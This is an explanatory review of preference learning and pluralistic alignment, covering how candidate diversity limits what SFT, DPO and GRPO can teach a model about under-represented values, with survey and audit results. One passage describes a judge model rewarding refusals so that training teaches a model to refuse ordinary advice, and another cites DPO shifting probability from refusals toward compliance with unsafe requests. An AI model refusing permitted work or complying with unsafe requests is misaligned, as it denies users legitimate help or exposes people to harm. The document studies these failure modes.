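# Steering Language Models Toward Under-Represented Values by Preference Learning from Diverse Candidates

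## Preference comparisons, candidate sets and under-represented values

In preference learning, developers show people several answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a language model to give more answers like it. People can choose only from the answers they are shown, which limits what developers can learn from their choices. This limit matters most for people whose values the model rarely expresses.

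A user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want a reply that affirms their faith and wishes them strength from it, or a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses this message to show how preference data can miss what some users want. If a developer samples four replies from a model and all four are secular, a religious participant can only pick the one they dislike least, and that choice becomes training data. Adding participants does not help, because they all face the same sort of choice. The example is only an illustration, but the same researchers found that the usual English answers of 21 models leaned heavily to one side of such divides.

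Survey researchers encountered this problem long ago because the options on a questionnaire affect which opinions a population appears to hold. In preference learning, a language model usually writes the options being compared.

An obvious remedy is to vary the candidate answers on purpose. The question is whether training on comparisons between these answers moves a model toward the values of an under-represented population, meaning people whose preferred answers the model seldom gives by default. Such a population may well be most of a country, and it can span several countries.

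### From a prompt to a trained model

A model generates a candidate set for a prompt, usually two to four answers. Developers ordinarily use temperature sampling, in which the model writes each candidate independently and a setting called the temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. A person then reads the set and picks one answer. In some experiments a second language model, the judge model, picks instead, using a written description of the value to look for. A pick from four candidates gives three preference comparisons, because the chosen answer was preferred to each of the other three. These comparisons don't record how good the chosen answer was, so they look the same whether it was exactly what the person wanted or only less bad than the others.

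Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the simplest use of the records. It trains the model to reproduce the chosen answers and ignores the rejected ones.

Methods that also use the rejected answers need an assumption about how preferences produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Give every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The chance that a person prefers y to another answer y′ is then

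P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between scores, so raising every score for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change it.

A reward model learns to supply these scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which adjusts the reward model to minimize the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))) over all comparisons between a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The sum falls as the scores of chosen answers rise relative to those of rejected ones. The formula ignores which annotator made each choice. If half the annotators firmly want the religious condolence and the other half the secular one, the best-fitting scores are equal, just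 as they would be if no annotator had a preference. Halpern and colleagues say that this approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise.

The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, under a restraint, because a model that chases the score alone can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The restraint is the KL penalty. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of answers, π, has moved from the original model's, π₀. Training looks for the π that maximises

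average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

A large β keeps the model close to its original answers, as in Zhang and colleagues' notation. Halpern and colleagues write the weight as 1/β, so a large β in their notation restrains the model only weakly. In an idealised setting, the best π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Because training multiplies the original probabilities, rare answers become more common only slowly. If the original model gives a religious condolence once in a thousand replies and β is 1, scoring it two points above every other reply raises that to about seven in a thousand.

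Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves this formula for r. The score of an answer is then β times the logarithm of π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels out of the Bradley-Terry difference. The developer can therefore use the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores and train directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

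Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of new answers to each prompt during training, and each answer receives a score. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, each group had four answers, and a judge model scored each one by comparing it with an answer drawn at random from the candidate set. The candidates therefore still affect training, although the model can also produce an answer unlike any of them.

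### Two axes of values as a test case

To find out whether training has changed a model's values, Zhang and colleagues use two axes to identify the values an answer expresses. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew these axes from the World Values Survey, a long-running project in which representative national samples answer a standard questionnaire on religion, family, work, politics and other topics. Inglehart and Welzel used factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated answers. The questions they analyzed included how important God is in a respondent's life, whether abortion is justifiable, and how proud the respondent is of their nation.

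One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values stress reason, scientific evidence and individual autonomy, and are associated with greater acceptance of social change. Of the two condolences, the one that invokes the mourner's faith is closer to the traditional pole, and the one about healing with time is closer to the secular-rational pole.

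The other axis runs from survival to self-expression. Survival values put economic and physical security first and go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values prioritize autonomy, diversity, environmental protection and a say in political and economic decisions. For their human survey, Zhang and colleagues had a model write answers near each pole to ordinary requests. One request was for a letter to a friend after a long silence. In the survival letter, the writer finds the world unforgiving at times and wants to hold on to the relationships that keep a person strong. In the self-expression letter, the writer admits to being nervous and hopes to share true feelings. A less clear example is a request for a social media post about a trip to Argentina. The answer labeled "survival" is a cheerful list of glaciers, wines and waterfalls, and it is hard to find any concern with security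 in it.

According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), human belief systems reduce to these two dimensions, and the drift of richer and better-educated populations toward the secular and self-expressive poles is part of an "emancipatory moral progression". A test can use the axes without assuming either claim, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many human values fall outside them. They use the axes because these are broad, well known and correlated with common political divides. A data set useful for learning differing values should therefore at least reveal where people stand on them, and one that fails to do so is unlikely to capture finer differences. Success on two axes does not establish success on other values, so Zhang and colleagues call their positive result weaker than their negative one.

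They had some evidence that the axes suit chatbot answers. In a preliminary study with about 200 people in each of five countries, the two Inglehart-Welzel axes distinguished people's preferences best of the four dimensions they tried, which included gender roles and individualism versus collectivism. In their larger survey, however, the axes did not explain differences between countries on everyday prompts, as they do in the World Values Survey. The large differences were among people within each country, which is a good reason not to use "population" and "nation" as synonyms.

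### Steering, mirroring and laying out the range

Pluralistic alignment is the effort to make models serve people whose values differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it. A steerable model receives a perspective or a population along with the question and faithfully reflects it in the answer. A distributional model gives each possible answer as often as a chosen population would. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers together, and is named after the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable opinion.

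*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A steerable model instructed to prioritize access for people with limited mobility has to follow that priority coherently. A distributional model has to match the shares of opinion, which in this invented example are 50% for broad expansion, 30% for expansion with exemptions and 20% for no change. An Overton answer has to cover all three positions.

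A model can achieve one of these aims without achieving another, as the example of the bereaved user shows. If 30 in 100 people want a religious condolence, a purely distributional chatbot would send one to about 30 in 100 mourners, regardless of what each of them believes. An Overton answer would offer both religious and secular comfort, which might suit neither group. A steerable model could give each mourner the fitting reply if the conversation or settings indicate which one that is.

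Training on varied candidates is most relevant to steerability, though it doesn't quite fit the definition. Sorensen and colleagues have in mind a single model that takes the perspective as an input, whereas fine-tuning on one population's choices produces a separate model with a new default, which may be as hard to steer as the old one. Zhang and colleagues trained such single-value models only as a test and do not advocate deploying them. Steering also requires developers to decide which perspectives to allow, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes. Sources differ on whether steering includes personalization, the fitting of a model to a single user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as a form of steering. Wu and Bodhwani treat it separately because predicting one user's preferences does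 not show that a system represents disagreement in a population.

Zhang and colleagues argue that all of these aims depend on first learning how preferences differ. A developer who does not know that some mourners want a religious reply cannot steer a model toward it, cannot give it the right share of replies, and is likely to leave it out of a range of views. Besides comparisons, Sorensen and colleagues also suggest training on opinion surveys or more text from the population in question. For Overton answers, a developer could write out the reasonable views by hand.

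### Which results would settle the question

The hypothesis is that variety among the candidates causes a model to learn values it otherwise would not. A fair test changes only the candidates and keeps the same prompts, original model, training method and person or judge model choosing between them. After training, the tuned and original models answer prompts that were not used in training, and a judge decides which answer better expresses the target value. The win rate is the tuned model's average score across these comparisons, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. For example, 60 wins, 20 ties and 20 losses give a win rate of 0.70. A win rate of 0.5 means that neither model did better overall.

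If the claim is right, the win rate should be well above 0.5 after training on varied candidates and close to 0.5 after training on similar ones. The evidence is stronger if this gap appears with several training methods and at both poles of an axis, because a gap limited to one method or one pole might come from that method's settings or from a lean the model already had. The claim fails if both kinds of candidate set give about the same win rate. If both rates stay near 0.5, something other than the candidates is limiting the training. If both rise equally, similar candidates were already good enough.

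A high win rate can be misleading. For example, a model that added a blessing to every packing list would win comparisons on traditional values, but few people who hold those values would like its answers. Wu and Bodhwani therefore distinguish between moving away from a model's default and moving toward the people concerned. They say the tuned model's answers should be closer than the original's to independent evidence of what the population prefers. Answers should change little on questions where the group barely differs from others, and unrelated abilities should be preserved. Testing this requires judgements from the population itself. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the same judge model labels the training data and scores the results, so the experiments can establish only whether a given set of candidates lets a model learn the judge's preference.

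## Testing whether a model's usual answers include what people want

Before collecting any comparisons, a developer can check whether a model already gives the answers that a population prefers. If it often does, deliberately varying the candidates adds little. The developer picks a value dimension, such as traditional to secular-rational, and a list of ordinary prompts. For each prompt, the developer prepares one answer near each pole and one balanced answer, then asks people to choose. The model answers the same prompts in its own words, and a judge decides which side of the balanced answer each reply falls on. For the bereaved user, this shows how many people pick the religious condolence and how often the model writes one.

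Many earlier audits asked models opinion-survey questions. Zhang and colleagues avoided this because the values a model expresses in a questionnaire often differ from those in its ordinary answers. It is also unclear how a person's general attitudes, such as those to abortion, translate into a preference for one chatbot reply over another.

### What 15,000 people chose

For the audit, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the national population on age, gender, education and region. The 60 prompts covered everyday uses of a chatbot, such as asking who the Normans were, how to overcome stage fright, or what to say in a funny wedding toast for a groom the speaker used to date. Each participant saw 20 randomly chosen prompts in the local language. In India, half the participants read Hindi and half read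 English.

Every prompt came with four answers of two or three sentences. One was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, where most of the researchers worked. The same model wrote the other three when the researchers asked it for different perspectives on a value dimension. The researchers selected and labeled these three by hand, one for each pole of the dimension and one balanced. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of the two Inglehart-Welzel axes.

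Each choice scored 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one. A participant's position on each axis was the average score of their choices on it, so two secular answers, one balanced and one traditional would give 0.625. The main analysis excluded choices of the default Llama answer. In all five countries, the scores had a single peak around the balanced point, with a substantial number of people in each of the four quadrants.

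Some of that spread is noise, because each person's scores are based on only a few choices. On average, 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two axes. Americans picked the default 61% of the time, which leaves five or six scored choices per person, or fewer than three per axis if the prompts divide evenly. A person with no leaning who picked at random among the three labeled answers three times would score one third or less 37% of the time. The survey is therefore good evidence that people often want a traditional or survival answer, but weaker evidence about how many people want one consistently.

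### How the researchers arrived at 41%

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, write 20 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one that participants had seen and judged which was more secular-rational or more self-expressive. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts conflicted, the more confident one counted, so ties were rare. On answers the researchers had labeled by hand, GPT-4o was right 80 to 84% of the time on the traditional to secular-rational axis and 88 to 91% on the self-expression axis, with little difference between languages.

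Averaging over the prompts gave 20 scores for each model. In English, nearly all the scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expressive quadrant.

To compare the models with people, the researchers took the models' lowest score on each axis and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. In a made-up example with minimums of 0.55 and 0.60, a person who scored 0.70 and 0.65 would count as inside the models' range, but a person who scored 0.90 and 0.50 would not. Requiring people to pass on both axes lowers the total a good deal. If 64% of people passed on each axis and the two were unrelated, only 41% would pass on both.

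The figure differs from the share of people who would be happy with the models' answers. Someone who wants a traditional reply to half their requests and a secular reply to the rest scores 0.5 and may well fall outside the range, even though the models' answers suit them half the time. But the method also makes the models look better in one respect, because a single outlier extends the range for all 21 and adding more models can only raise the percentage.

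The two sets of scores are also less comparable than they look. People chose among short answers, whereas the models' answers had no length limit, which left more room for a phrase about inclusivity that could decide the judge's choice. Because the judge rarely allowed a tie, an answer only slightly more secular than the balanced one scored a full point, so a model with a slight but consistent secular lean could score close to 1. If the balanced answer is a little more traditional than the true middle, every model will look more secular than it is. The researchers also chose each prompt's value dimension partly to fit the default Llama answer, which may have favored dimensions on which Llama and similar models already leaned.

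### The default answer was popular

A bigger problem with the 41% figure is that it leaves out the choices most favorable to the models. Zhang and colleagues excluded the default Llama answer because it usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, so counting it would have given participants two options near one pole and only one near the other. But participants picked it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from picking at random among four answers.

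For an American who was content with the default on 12 of 20 prompts, the analysis therefore includes only the other eight, and the 41% does not mean that models fail the remaining 59%. When the researchers put the default choices back, preferences shifted toward self-expression, but a significant share of people in each country still scored on the survival side. Scores on the traditional to secular-rational axis remained balanced.

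The default answer's popularity doesn't show that most Americans want secular values from a chatbot, either. It was the only one of the four that Llama wrote without instructions to convey a perspective, and people may have found it more natural or useful. People also often chose one of the other three answers, in 39% of choices in the United States and 65% in India. Some of those choices went to balanced or secular answers, so the demand for traditional and survival answers is smaller than these percentages. It is still large enough that a model which almost never writes such answers leaves out something people want.

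### A country is a poor stand-in for a value group

The five countries differed in how popular the default was but otherwise looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because their prompts were everyday and non-political. A survey question about God is likely to divide people differently from a choice between headlines for a blog post about a vacation in Miami. Countries lie far apart on the well-known Inglehart-Welzel map, but the map shows only the average position of each country's respondents, as *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Two countries can have different averages even when their citizens' values overlap a great deal.

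On prompts like these, a developer who recruited annotators in India to learn traditional values would get a mix of preferences fairly similar to the American one. Grouping people by what they choose would be better. It is not known whether the same holds for prompts about marriage or religious duty, and five countries are a small sample of the world.

### How often four answers include a missing value

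For preference learning, coverage matters more than the models' average position. Coverage is the share of candidate sets with at least one answer that expresses a given value. With ordinary temperature sampling, mean coverage across the models was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values, so 85% of the sets of four had no traditional answer and 70% had no survival answer. Zhang and colleagues also write that 60-80% of sets lack such an answer, which doesn't match these more exact averages.

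If every prompt were alike, 15% coverage would mean about one traditional answer in 25, and 30% coverage about one survival answer in 12, but prompts probably differ. A model may often mention family in a wedding toast but never mention faith in a condolence, and drawing a few more condolences would then not produce one that mentions faith. An audit should therefore report coverage for each prompt as well as the average.

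Raising the temperature makes a model's replies more varied. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a reply opens in a secular way with probability 0.99 and in a religious way with probability 0.01. At T = 2, the probability of the religious opening rises to about 9%. But the same change applies to every later word, so unsuitable words also become more likely and the text can stop making sense. At moderate temperatures, most of the added variety is in phrasing. For example, the model might write "grief takes time" instead of "healing takes time", but the two replies express the same values.

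Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relation between temperature and the values the answers covered, but they report no results above a temperature of 1.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested temperatures up to 2. They collected about 26,000 real chatbot requests with no single right answer and had each model answer 100 of them 50 times each. To keep the text coherent at high temperature, they used min-p sampling, which discards words much less likely than the most likely one. They measured similarity with embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts on related topics get similar lists. At a temperature of 2, 61.2% of pairs of answers from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that min-p doesn't increase diversity,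 so its failure is little evidence about other remedies. They got reliably more varied answers by changing the prompt, which is also how Zhang and colleagues later raise coverage.

The 21 models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese as in English, but less strongly. In Hindi, some of them moved toward traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B praised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but in Hindi it listed free access without economic barriers, neutral and accurate information, and time saved.

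The Hindi text is also plainer, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift comes from values and how much from less detailed answers. The judge was about as accurate in Hindi as in English, at least on the short labeled answers, so its errors are not an obvious explanation. If the shift is real, an Indian user may get different values from the same model depending on the language they use, and some models can produce these answers but don't do so by default in English. Zhang and colleagues suggest writing candidates in one language and translating them into another to add variety, but they have not tried it.

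### Do different models still answer alike?

Sampling from several developers' models could produce varied candidates if those models had different defaults. But all 21 models in the audit, which date from 2024 and early 2025, leaned the same way in English. Later studies test whether models resemble each other more generally.

Jiang and colleagues found that answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

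Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this comparison is too easy, because two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format even when their ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original data did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains under the stricter test. They also found considerable convergence when they asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. Of the answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest used many rarer images, such as a pickpocket or a glacier. If the same pattern holds for values, models already give the neglected answers occasionally, and a developer can try to make them more common.

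*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models with people, which neither of these experiments did. It reports that answers from 23 models were more alike than human answers in almost all the languages tested, although it had only about three human annotators per prompt.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes in 120 web documents with 18 models' rankings of the same documents' sentences by importance. With 14 sentences chosen per reader or model in a typical document, two readers agreed on about four, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, agreed on almost nine. Much of this overlap comes from sentence position, but after removing that effect, the typical pair of models still agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers. Pairs of 2026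 models agreed about three times as much as pairs from 2024. The comparison somewhat favors the models because the researchers kept each model's top choices but sampled each reader's at random. Treating both alike halved the gap between the two leading models and the readers. Both researchers work at the highlighting company Glasp. Their study measured what readers and models consider important, which is not the same as their values.

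*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides partly contrary evidence. It compared answers from 18 models released from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures, from overall meaning to the use of headings. Each measure was scored by how close the distance between two models' answers was to the distance between two answers from the same model. A score of 1 means that switching models adds no variety, and a score of 0 means that it adds as much as switching to an unrelated prompt and model. The score was 0.905 for embeddings, but only 0.341 for overlap in exact wording and 0.101 for the way answers end. Over the three years, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21.

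Both trends can be true because models may increasingly agree on what matters in a text while differing more in how they word and arrange an answer. A different layout doesn't help someone who wants a religious condolence, but Qiu and colleagues also found persistent differences in detailed content, where different values might appear. Their human ratings give another reason to be cautious about embeddings. Embedding scores had a correlation of only 0.417 with people's judgments of whether two answers meant the same thing, compared with 0.606 for sentence-by-sentence matching. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on the chosen baseline and on which models and questions are included.

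Few of these studies measure values directly. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) did so in *Knowing But Not Doing*, using 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. They had five American and five Chinese models choose between actions that expressed different values, such as security, tradition or self-direction, and recorded how often each model chose each value. The models' profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. Among 47 Americans, the correlations ranged from -0.79 to 0.98. Part of this difference is again noise, because each person's profile is based on about 110 answers and each model's on thousands, and people who saw a dilemma twice repeated their choice only 69% of the time.

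The models' value profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the average human profile. The models thus ranked values much as the average person did and showed little of the variation around that average. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), however, reports that most leading models match a value profile outside the natural human range. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation measures how similar the patterns of priorities are and doesn't measure how strong the priorities are. Huang and colleagues also found that the models' scores were higher than people's.

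*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a shared default. The study gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2, 50 cases in which two recommendations were medically reasonable but favored different values. In one case, the choice was whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Each model answered each case ten times at a temperature of 1, and 11 of the 12 gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The 25 physicians who judged the same cases were far more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. But the models differed from one another in how they weighed the patient's autonomy against benefit, harm and justice, and most fell within the range of differences among the physicians.

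On these cases, asking one model repeatedly would rarely produce a different recommendation, but asking several models often might. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for several models on everyday prompts. The forced choice may explain the difference, since a model that has to recommend one of two actions can't give a blandly secular answer that offends nobody. Developers would need to run the audit on the prompts and models they intend to use. They would also need to measure coverage again, because these later studies did not measure it on the two axes, and the 15% and 30% figures may no longer hold for the models of 2026.

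## Why values missing from the candidates cannot be learned

In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, 85% of the candidate sets had no traditional answer. How much a model can learn about a value from a choice among such candidates depends on how much they differ on that value. We can derive this from the Bradley-Terry model alone.

### What one comparison can reveal

Put every answer on an axis from fully secular (0) to fully traditional (1). Suppose a person's score for an answer is w times its position on this axis, plus points for everything else they like about it. The developer wants to learn w. If two answers are d apart on the axis and otherwise alike, the person picks the more traditional one with probability p = σ(wd). The Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown number, is then

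p(1 − p)d²

for each comparison. Information adds up over independent comparisons, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

When d is 0, the person is equally likely to pick either answer, whatever w is, so the developer learns nothing about w from the choice. When w is 1 and the answers are a full point apart, the person picks the more traditional one 73% of the time, and the information per comparison is 0.197. If the answers are only 0.1 apart, the person picks the more traditional one 52.5% of the time, and the information falls to 0.0025. Estimating w with a standard error of 0.2 would take about 127 comparisons in the first case and about 10,000 in the second, or about 79 times as many. Two secular condolences, one of which wishes the mourner peace, might be about 0.1 apart.

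On this calculation, a weight can be learned even when coverage is low. If 15% of sets include a clearly traditional answer, 10,000 prompts give 1,500 such sets, which is plenty if one weight describes what people want on every prompt. But someone may want faith in a condolence and not in a packing list, and if most of the 1,500 sets concern wedding toasts, they may provide little information about either. The traditional answers may also differ from the rest in some other way. If they are always longer, no amount of data can separate a preference for tradition from a preference for length, because only the part of d that length doesn't predict adds information about w.

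### How many answers a developer would have to draw

If a model expresses a value in a share q of its replies to a prompt, the chance that n independent draws include the value at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

In the audit, coverage was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values, which implies that q is about 4% and 8.5%, respectively. Raising coverage to 95% would take about 74 draws for traditional values and 34 for survival values, and few people would read 74 condolence messages to choose one.

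These numbers assume the most favorable case, in which q is the same for every prompt. If half the prompts never produce a traditional answer and the rest produce one 8.5% of the time, four draws still give 15% coverage, but more draws can never raise it above 50%. If q is instead 1% on half the prompts and 7.3% on the rest, four draws again give 15% coverage, but reaching 95% takes about 230 draws.

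Training on random pairs is even harder, because when q is 4%, two independent draws differ on this value less than 8% of the time.

### How SFT, DPO and GRPO respond

SFT copies the chosen answers, so coverage limits what it can achieve. If a person picks a traditional answer whenever there is one and otherwise picks at random, then at 15% coverage, 15% of their picks are traditional. A model that reproduces those picks perfectly will also give traditional answers 15% of the time.

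Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, derive the exact gain when people choose between two answers from the original model and SFT reproduces the winners perfectly. Give each answer a number, its average chance of beating another answer from the same model. Then

win rate = 0.5 + 2 · (variance of that number across the model's answers),

averaged over prompts. For the person in the example, the tuned model's win rate is 0.52 if the original gives traditional answers 4% of the time and 0.625 if it gives them half the time. If it never gives them, the variance is zero and the win rate stays at 0.5. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, SFT performed about as well as the theory predicts.

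For one pair of chosen and rejected answers, DPO moves the model's parameters in the direction

β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)].

Here ∇ is the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. The number m starts at zero and is β times how much training has so far raised log π(y⁺ | x) relative to log π(y⁻ | x).

The probability of a secular answer is the probability that the model writes a secular reply times the probability of that particular wording given that the reply is secular. If both answers in a comparison are secular, the gradient of the logarithm of the first factor appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The remaining gradient moves probability from one secular wording to another. In a real network, this update can still change the first factor, because the parameters that control wording also influence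 values. A step that favors a warmer phrase may make religious replies slightly more or less likely, but the direction of that change does not depend on anyone's preference about religion.

If values come in degrees, each pair pushes the model along the value axis in proportion to d, the gap between its two candidates. The pushes are also less consistent in direction when d is small. With w = 1 and 1,000 pairs one point apart, 731 choices push the model toward tradition at the start of training and 269 push it back, for a net push of 462 units. With 1,000 pairs 0.1 points apart, 525 choices push it toward tradition and 475 push it back, each with a tenth of the strength, so the net push is 5 units.

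In GRPO, the number that compares an answer's score with its group's average is the advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

If all the answers tie, every advantage is zero, so only the KL penalty still influences the model, and it pulls the model back toward its original answers.

Exact ties are uncommon when a judge model has to pick a winner in nearly every comparison. Suppose one of four secular condolences wins its comparison and the other three lose. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the advantages are about 1.73 for the winner and −0.58 for each loser. These advantages would be the same if the winner were the only religious condolence in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference, so a response that wins because of a stray phrase gets the same advantage as one that wins because it expresses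 the value.

### What the model learns instead

When the candidates all express the same values, people choose between them on other grounds. A mourner who sees four secular condolences may pick the shortest or the warmest. Over many such choices, the model learns to be brief or warm if people share that preference, since preferences that vary at random from person to person roughly cancel out. The training may look successful because the model changes and people like the new answers better, even though the share of religious replies stays the same.

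A judge model told to pick the more traditional answer can reward the wrong trait when neither candidate expresses traditional values. Suppose a user asks for advice about moving in with a partner before marriage, and one candidate is encouraging while the other declines to give personal advice. The judge has to choose, and it may well pick the refusal because it at least doesn't endorse the plan. Training on enough choices like this would teach the model to refuse.

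DPO can also change the probability of answers that nobody compared. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that training on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen answer and of an answer with a similar meaning. When they trained on many pairs together, the probability of many chosen answers fell, which researchers call likelihood displacement. This is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, but *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports cases in which probability moved from refusals that annotators preferred to answers that complied with unsafe requests.

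Chance can mislead DPO about answers that are rare in the data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people sometimes pick the answer they like less. If a religious condolence appears once and loses, DPO has only that comparison to learn from. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, construct a case with three possible answers in which the original model is already the best one available. A good answer that seldom appears in the data has at least a 10% chance of losing by accident, and DPO and several of its variants then make the model clearly worse. Adding SFT on the chosen answers doesn't prevent this. In a companion case, a poor answer that seldom appears wins by chance and becomes common. A developer who raises the temperature to get more variety is likely to run into both problems, since many of the extra answers will appear only once.

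### Values a model never expresses and values it rarely expresses

The KL-penalized optimum multiplies each answer's probability under the original model by a factor that depends on its score, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero however high its score. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO. In one training step, an answer's log-probability relative to the original model changes in proportion to both how often the answer appears in the data and the gap between its actual win rate and the win rate the model predicts. An answer that never appears therefore gets no update. The proof treats answers as unrelated, which is why the similar answer in their experiment could still gain.

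A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, because it assigns some probability to every possible next word. In practice, "never" means too rarely to appear in any number of responses a developer could realistically sample. Zhang and colleagues say that the models have learned the neglected values but don't express them by default. An average q of 4% is consistent with this, although q could still be close to zero on many individual prompts.

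*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the original model misses part of the range of answers. It compares DPO, which trains offline on a fixed set of comparisons, with online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers and a reward model scores them. The paper's guarantee for DPO requires that no possible model gives any answer more than C times as often as the original does, for some fixed number C. The larger C is, the weaker the guarantee. If the original model gives traditional answers 4% of the time, a model that always gave them would require a C of at least 25.

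If the original model gives some answer zero probability, no such C exists. For that case, Song and colleagues construct a DPO solution that fits the scores of the observed answers almost perfectly but gives the unseen answer some probability, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Online reinforcement learning with bounded rewards avoids this because its KL penalty applies to the answers the model currently writes. It therefore needs such a C only for models within a limited KL distance of the original. Rashidinejad and Tian object that the DPO failure relies on events whose probability approaches zero. Even if the result holds in practice, it shows that DPO can shift probability toward answers nobody judged, not that online training finds the answers people want.

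Song and colleagues also qualify the claim that missing answers cannot be learned. In one simulation, they gave each of 100 answers 16 numerical features and based its score on a weighted sum of them. They trained on 10,000 comparisons among 50 of the answers, leaving out the best one. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning still raised the probability of the best answer, because the comparisons showed which features people liked. When they treated 500 answers as unrelated and trained on only half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half but had no information about which of those answers were good.

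The data therefore doesn't have to contain the exact answer a person wants, but the answers it does contain must differ on the relevant feature. In the successful simulation, the 50 visible answers varied in all 16 directions. If they had all had the same position on the value axis, training could not have found the weight for that axis. Condolences that differ faintly in religious tone could in principle teach a model to write openly religious ones, but this would require the number of extra comparisons calculated earlier.

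### Can online training find the missing answers?

If a model writes a traditional answer 4% of the time, online training can reward that answer whenever it appears, make it more common, and so find it more easily the next time. SFT in repeated rounds shows how quickly this can work. In each round, the current model writes four candidates, a person picks a traditional one whenever possible, and the next model reproduces the picks. After k rounds, the share of traditional answers is

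1 − (1 − q)^(4^k).

A share of 4% rises to 15%, 48% and then 93% over three rounds, and a share of 0.1% reaches 98% after six. Each round multiplies the effective number of draws by four, so three rounds have the same effect as 64 draws, but nobody has to read 64 answers at once.

This is the best case for the argument. It assumes error-free choices, perfect training, fresh judgments in every round, no KL penalty to the original model, and traditional answers on every prompt. On a prompt where q is zero, it stays at zero in every round unless the model carries over what it learned on other prompts.

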